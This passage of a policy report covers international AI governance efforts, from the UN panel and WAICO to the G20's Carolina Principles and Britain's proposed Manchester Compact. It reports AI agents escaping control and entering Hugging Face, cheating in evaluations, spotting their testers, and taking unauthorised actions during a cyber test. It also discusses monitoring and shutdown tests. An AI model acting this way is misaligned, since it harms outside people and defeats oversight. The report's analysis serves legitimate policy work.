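The United Nations panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from the economy to child safety, and plans its first full report for 2027. The main warning, as the United Nations (2026) summarised it, is that governments need evidence to act, but the evidence may come too late. Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

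*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, highlights several of the United Nations panel's findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter or agree with their users.

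### What a panel can do without making rules

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought this would politicise the panel's work on evidence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did draw a political conclusion, telling governments at the launch, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

This division of labour has worked elsewhere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988, does not prescribe policy, but its first assessment, in 1990, helped persuade governments to negotiate the UN climate treaty they adopted in 1992. The scientists gave negotiators an agreed account of the problem, so governments that did not want to act had to give reasons other than the science.

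An AI panel can help in similar ways. A health ministry in a small country may have nobody who can evaluate a company's claims about a chatbot, but it can use the panel's findings for free. A legislator can cite them when an industry group denies that a harm exists. The findings could also make the Convention's vague words easier to apply. For example, if the panel reported that a certain kind of watermark usually survived editing, a government would find it harder to call a weaker one "adequate".

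The panel plans a thematic brief on how well different governance instruments work. This could be its most useful publication for lawmakers, since hardly anyone has measured whether published safety frameworks or content tests reduce harm.

But the panel cannot issue subpoenas or otherwise make a company hand over test results. Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders see little of how leading laboratories reduce risks internally, beyond what the companies publish. California's attorney general needed subpoenas to learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

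The speed of AI progress also makes it difficult to keep annual reports current. If agents' abilities double every four to seven months, they grow roughly three- to eightfold between one report and the next. Shorter briefs help, provided the panel can agree on them quickly.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers.

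The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share practices. The General Assembly gave it topics that include safe and trustworthy AI, transparency, accountability and human oversight. The Dialogue has no power to adopt binding rules, but López, one of its two co-chairs, spoke before the Geneva meeting of a process that would produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

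The main outcome was a summary by the co-chairs. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
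- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these points specifies an action that a government or company must take. The four areas do not include transparency or human oversight, although both are in the Dialogue's mandate.

The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, suggest why. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That order makes sense for a government whose schools lack reliable internet. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, asked the meeting for financing and measurable progress. The co-chairs' summary recorded calls for more investment, but the four areas include no funding amount or deadline.

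### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has proposed a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025 and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The Chinese government presents WAICO as a response to poorer countries that want to close the digital divide. President Xi Jinping said AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" instead of one country's "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

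On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent organisation based in Shanghai that follows the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, but it mentions no specific duty on transparency or safety. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, China became the first of the 38 founding members at that time to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

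Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Speakers at the Brookings discussion a week later saw WAICO as an exercise in optics with no clear commitments, and noted the absence of Western countries. They also said that few African countries had joined, although ten of the first 29 signatories were African. Some participants thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy.

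### The American objection

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He argued that a good future with AI depends on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and national sovereignty rather than on bureaucratic management.

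The United States took part in Geneva only at working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

The administration does cooperate with partners it chooses. Its Pax Silica initiative, which began in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The initiative's non-binding declaration had 24 signatories after a June 2026 summit in Washington. At the summit, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, so at least one government considers the two compatible.

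The concern about central control has some basis. China's national standard for chatbots treats harm to the "national image" as a safety risk. If a world body had to define "safe AI" in terms that China accepted, the definition might include censorship, or might be so vague that each government could read its own policy into it. A country that protects free speech in its constitution would not want either definition.

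But this objection does not apply to the UN panel or the Dialogue. The panel writes reports and the Dialogue hosts discussions, so neither can control an American company. The administration may fear that they will gain more power, but the United States could resist that more easily by taking a leading role in them.

### Do universal bodies settle for too little?

Critics often say that universal bodies can agree only on what their least willing member accepts. The four points from Geneva support this criticism, because almost any government, including those that censor chatbots and those that oppose regulation, could endorse them without changing a law.

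However, a smaller membership does not guarantee a stricter text. The countries that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty were mostly democracies with similar views on human rights, yet they still left each government largely free to decide how to treat companies and national security, and what "appropriate" means. Governments dislike binding themselves in any forum. The treaty still goes further than the Geneva summary by requiring a complaints procedure, an independent oversight body and regular reports.

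The main reply to the criticism is that smaller groups leave out countries that AI will affect. Kenya, for example, cannot just sign the Council of Europe's treaty. Because it did not help draft the text, it has to wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Some participants in the Brookings discussion saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Aneja and Gupta similarly call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when chances for international cooperation are shrinking.

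Attendance has limited value if the countries with most of the computing power do not engage. According to the panel, the United States and China together have about 90% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. A rule adopted by only the other 191 UN members would not cover most frontier models, though it could still govern how those 191 countries use AI in welfare offices and schools.

For now, the UN seems better suited to sharing evidence and providing technical help than to setting detailed duties. The Brookings participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on particular problems, such as responding to incidents with models that anyone can download. A modest agreement could still be worth having if it were specific, such as an agreement to report these incidents on a common form. This would be far less ambitious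 than creating a global regulator, but other governments could check whether a country had submitted the form.

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, the last session the General Assembly has authorised so far. The panel's mandate lasts three years, so unless the Assembly extends the Dialogue, the scientists will still be publishing reports after the forum meant to discuss them has ended.

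## Voluntary international commitments, from the OECD to the G20

Governments and AI companies signed non-binding texts on AI for years before the UN set up its panel. Some of these texts later gained force, usually because lawmakers copied them or somebody began asking companies what they had done. Two recent efforts come from the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union whose members make up most of the world economy. G20 ministers agreed the Carolina Principles in September 2026, under an American presidency. Britain holds the presidency in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

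### The OECD's principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. By then 47 governments had signed up, including the EU.

Under the principle on transparency and explainability, organisations should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. "Where feasible and useful", they should also give plain information about the data and factors behind an output. They should give anyone harmed by an output enough information to challenge it.

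Under the safety principle, systems should pose no "unreasonable" risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways.

A credit scorer could respond to the first principle by saying that an explanation was not feasible, and the OECD, which has no inspectors and hears no complaints, would not review that claim. The principles have had more effect through laws made by others, as when the EU took its definition of an AI system from the OECD. In June 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's text, which extended the commitments to China, India and Russia. The G20 did so before the OECD added its sentence about overriding and shutting down systems.

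### Eleven actions and a questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It came out of the Hiroshima process, which Japan had started that year. Its 11 recommended actions include testing for risks before and after release, using outside testers as well as the developers' own staff, publishing models' limitations, sharing information about incidents and protecting models against theft.

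The code did not include a way to tell whether a company had followed it. The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025 to address this. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and mark AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

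Nobody audits the answers. If a company writes that outside experts test its models "where appropriate", a reader cannot tell whether that means every model or one in ten. The common questions still make it easier to compare companies and notice which ones avoid a subject. A false answer might also become evidence in a consumer-protection case, like the public statements that plaintiffs have used against developers in California. But a vague answer carries little risk, and not replying carries even less.

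### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that Britain encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit and to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

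Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the evaluation group METR.

Eight companies had missed a deadline they had set for themselves, and they faced no consequences. But California and New York put the idea of a safety framework into their laws, and the EU put it into its Code of Practice. By then several companies had written one, so they could hardly argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. Lawmakers also copied the main weakness of the Seoul text, which is that each company chooses its own thresholds.

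The later summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, both countries and China joined a broad declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. Developers there promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. These promises are useful but concern adoption more than severe risk. Neither summit created a body to check whether companies were keeping the promises they had made in Seoul.

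### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, outside researchers Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers broke each promise into specific points and looked for public evidence that the company had met them.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numerical values needed to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

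A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might have excellent security and good reason to withhold details that could help attackers. But the public cannot tell that company from one with poor security, so the promise gives outsiders no assurance. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

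In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul summit on 65 criteria taken from risk management in dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across all twelve would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework gave a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a clear point at which development would pause. The criteria are demanding, and a high score would show only that a company had a good plan. A low score is more informative, because a company is unlikely to follow a strict rule it has not written down.

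The evidence from 2026 consists mostly of incidents, such as OpenAI's missing risk tiers. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. That would not clearly break the Seoul commitments, because companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by their home governments, and Anthropic is a US company.

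After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a committee letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

### The Carolina Principles

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026. The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* sets out 24 aims, which follow a technology from research through commercial testing to everyday use. The text never mentions AI or safety by name. A longer ministerial statement, G20 (2026), applies the same approach to AI.

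Four of the ideas matter most for regulation:

- Governments should apply existing sector rules where appropriate, because those regulators already understand the risks and have powers to enforce.
- New rules should deal only with "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address.
- Standards should be performance-based, so that companies can meet a goal in different ways.
- Countries should develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while still taking part in international discussions.

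A performance-based rule for brakes states the distance within which a car must stop, rather than the type of brake it must have. This lets engineers invent something better, and an inspector can test it with a tape measure. A similar rule for a hiring tool could, for instance, set a minimum share of qualified applicants that it must find.

The sector approach works well for that tool or for a diagnostic device. It helps little when an agent escapes from a laboratory test, because no product is on sale and no sector regulator is responsible. Under the principles' wording, this gap would justify a new rule.

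The principles' transparency provisions apply to governments, covering their regulations, purchasing and research funding. Neither G20 text contains a provision for AI developers to disclose risks or incidents. Under the principles, governments should also weigh the "opportunity cost" of delaying a technology, which is fair as long as they also weigh the harm an accident could cause. Every aim begins with "We aim to", which makes it hard for a government to breach one.

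The day before the ministers' agreement, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December, the United States would also press other members not to set up new AI oversight bodies.

### Britain's proposal

Three weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. He described the country as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Some other governments already wanted firmer rules, and that month Australia backed a 22-country declaration calling for compulsory checks before launch, independent evaluation and the sharing of incident data. The declaration set no common rules or penalties (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Австралия присоединилась к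 призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ*).

Burnham gave details on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
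- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

On the same day, the government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which has brought AI that improves itself without human involvement much closer. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could exceed people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" these will be adequate for much more capable systems.

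The guardrails are currently principles. The government said the AI Security Institute (AISI) would publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. AISI had already begun to describe good practice in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It hoped this work might later inform formal standards, but was "not seeking to mandate requirements". On 2 December it added *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring AI systems.

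### Testing human control

Testing whether AI "does what we want" requires first writing down what that is. Some developers publish model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) says there is little independent guidance on writing them. It offers some and lists eight open problems.

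One clear rule is that an agent must never enter an outside computer system without permission. If a tester runs the agent 300 times and sees no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. If a company runs the agent 100,000 times a day, a rate below 1% could still mean up to 1,000 violations daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a violation.

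Even those runs are useful evidence only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. AI Security Institute researchers found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. In another of their experiments, an agent in a closed test environment worked out which organisation was testing it and identified one of the operators. An agent that can do this might also behave better because it knows it is being tested.

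The second part of the guardrail is noticing when something goes wrong. The primer defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell from a system's actions and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A standard could have testers plant forbidden actions among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor catches.

It would also need a limit on false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and ten go wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones would raise about 1,009 alerts, of which nine would be real. Staff who find one real problem in every 112 alerts will soon stop reading them carefully.

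Stepping in is the easiest part to test. An inspector could order a stop without warning and time how long the company takes to halt every copy of the agent and cancel its passwords. But being able to stop an agent quickly doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed that it escaped, as California alleges happened at OpenAI.

Each of these tests covers only the model it is run on. The directors warn in their letter against assuming that the next model will pass, and AI Security Institute staff expect that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. A sensible standard would therefore require new tests for every major model, including during training.

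OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

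### Testing disclosure

Once a standard defines what companies must report, inspectors can easily check whether reports arrive on time. California's definition did not cover the Hugging Face incident because nobody was hurt. A G20 standard could cover any agent that enters an outside system without its operator's permission, whatever the damage, and require a report within 72 hours.

Finding out whether a company has reported everything is harder. OpenAI, for example, had publicly disclosed only about a third of the loss-of-control incidents that California's investigation found. Inspectors with access to a company's test logs could look for missing incidents by reading a random sample. Being "open about what they know" also means disclosing worries inside a company that never appear in a log, and those are likely to come out only if employees can report them safely.

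### Testing the independent checks

A standard for outside evaluation could specify how long before release testers get a model, whether it is the version customers will use, and whether testers may publish their results. It should also specify how much computing the model may use in a test. AI Security Institute researchers found that an agent's measured ability changes when they raise this limit, so a finding that a model cannot carry out an attack means little unless the limit is reported.

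An international network of testing bodies completed its first guide to good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

Containment rules should apply to evaluators as much as to developers. During a routine cyber test at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved as it did, and tightened its security.

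None of this helps if a company withholds its model, as Anthropic reportedly did. AISI's access depends on companies choosing to grant it, and a voluntary Compact would not change that.

### Testing public benefit

The fourth guardrail has two very different aims. One is to keep AI "out of the hands of bad actors." Experts can partly test this by trying to get a model to help with an attack and recording how many hours they need. The result can quickly become outdated, because AISI has published an automated technique that gets around even the best-defended systems.

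Open models, which anyone can download, are a larger problem. AI Security Institute tests found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Even perfect security for a closed model would delay a determined attacker by only about half a year, unless the standard also covered open models.

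An engineer cannot certify that AI is a "force for good". A government could count approved medicines or publish surveys of public confidence, but good advertising can also raise confidence. This guardrail would be more useful if negotiators dropped the question about confidence and kept the question about misuse.

### International principles before a British law

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The blogger oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for such regulation is stronger now, because the dangerous capabilities that were hypothetical in 2024 now exist.

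Burnham wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although in September a parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated bill. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safety rules, including no legal power to access models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. It noted that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

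The committee also gives the best reason for Burnham's approach, which is that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A law aimed mainly at American companies might also make the US government less willing to sign the Compact.

But the EU and California already regulate companies that sell to their residents, and Britain could do the same. It could require companies to show AISI any frontier model before selling it in the country. A company might respond by launching later in Britain, which is a real drawback, but the government could decide whether to accept it. The committee wants both domestic legislation and an international convention, and is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure the convention in 2027.

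Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the leaders' summit is in Manchester in November 2027, and Burnham himself told MPs that the world could not wait until then. Passing a short law now on access and incident reports would give him something to show other governments before the summit. The government plans to pass a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report an attack by an escaped AI agent, but the government's summary of the bill mentions no requirement for the agent's developer to report the escape.

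### Where the two G20 texts conflict

| | Carolina Principles | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | More research, investment and adoption | Human control over AI |
| Who should be open | Governments | Developers |
| Purpose of testing | Getting new technology into use | Checking how developers manage risks |
| International role | Voluntary cooperation between sovereign countries | Common guardrails and standards |
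| Status in early December 2026 | Agreed by ministers | Four headings, no agreed text |

The sharpest disagreement is over who decides whether a model is good enough. In their September statement, the G20 ministers said that consumers will "determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Customers can judge whether a chatbot writes well but not whether a developer would notice an escaped agent, and the people harmed by such an agent may never have been the developer's customers. The Compact's independent experts are meant to deal with risks that buyers cannot see.

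The preference for performance-based standards causes a less obvious conflict. Such a standard needs a measurable result, and the AISI directors doubt that anyone has reliable evidence about controlling much more capable systems. Governments may have to require specific precautions for those systems, such as keeping logs, isolating tests from the internet and pausing when a monitor fails. The Carolina Principles discourage rules of this type. They are right that detailed precautions go out of date, so such rules should probably have an expiry date.

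A new international inspectorate would also face American opposition. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. President Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX".

Still, the texts leave a good deal of common ground. The G20 principles allow new rules to fill gaps, and accept international standards and voluntary cooperation. The ministers also want less duplicate testing and better "measurement science for AI". Taylor (2026), a former White House official who set up the US testing centre and now runs an AI company, makes a similar proposal in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. He argues for public, standardised tests because the capacity to check AI is falling behind its capabilities. Britain could therefore present a shared test as a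 saving for developers, who would take it once instead of in twenty countries.

This would not require a new body. National institutes could agree on a test method and an incident form, then exchange the results. Britain and Canada similarly plan to exchange information on risks under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Each government would decide what to require at home and how to punish a breach. China would have to join separately, since it is outside the testing network. A company could still refuse to hand over its model unless its own government or a country where it sells had passed a law requiring it to.
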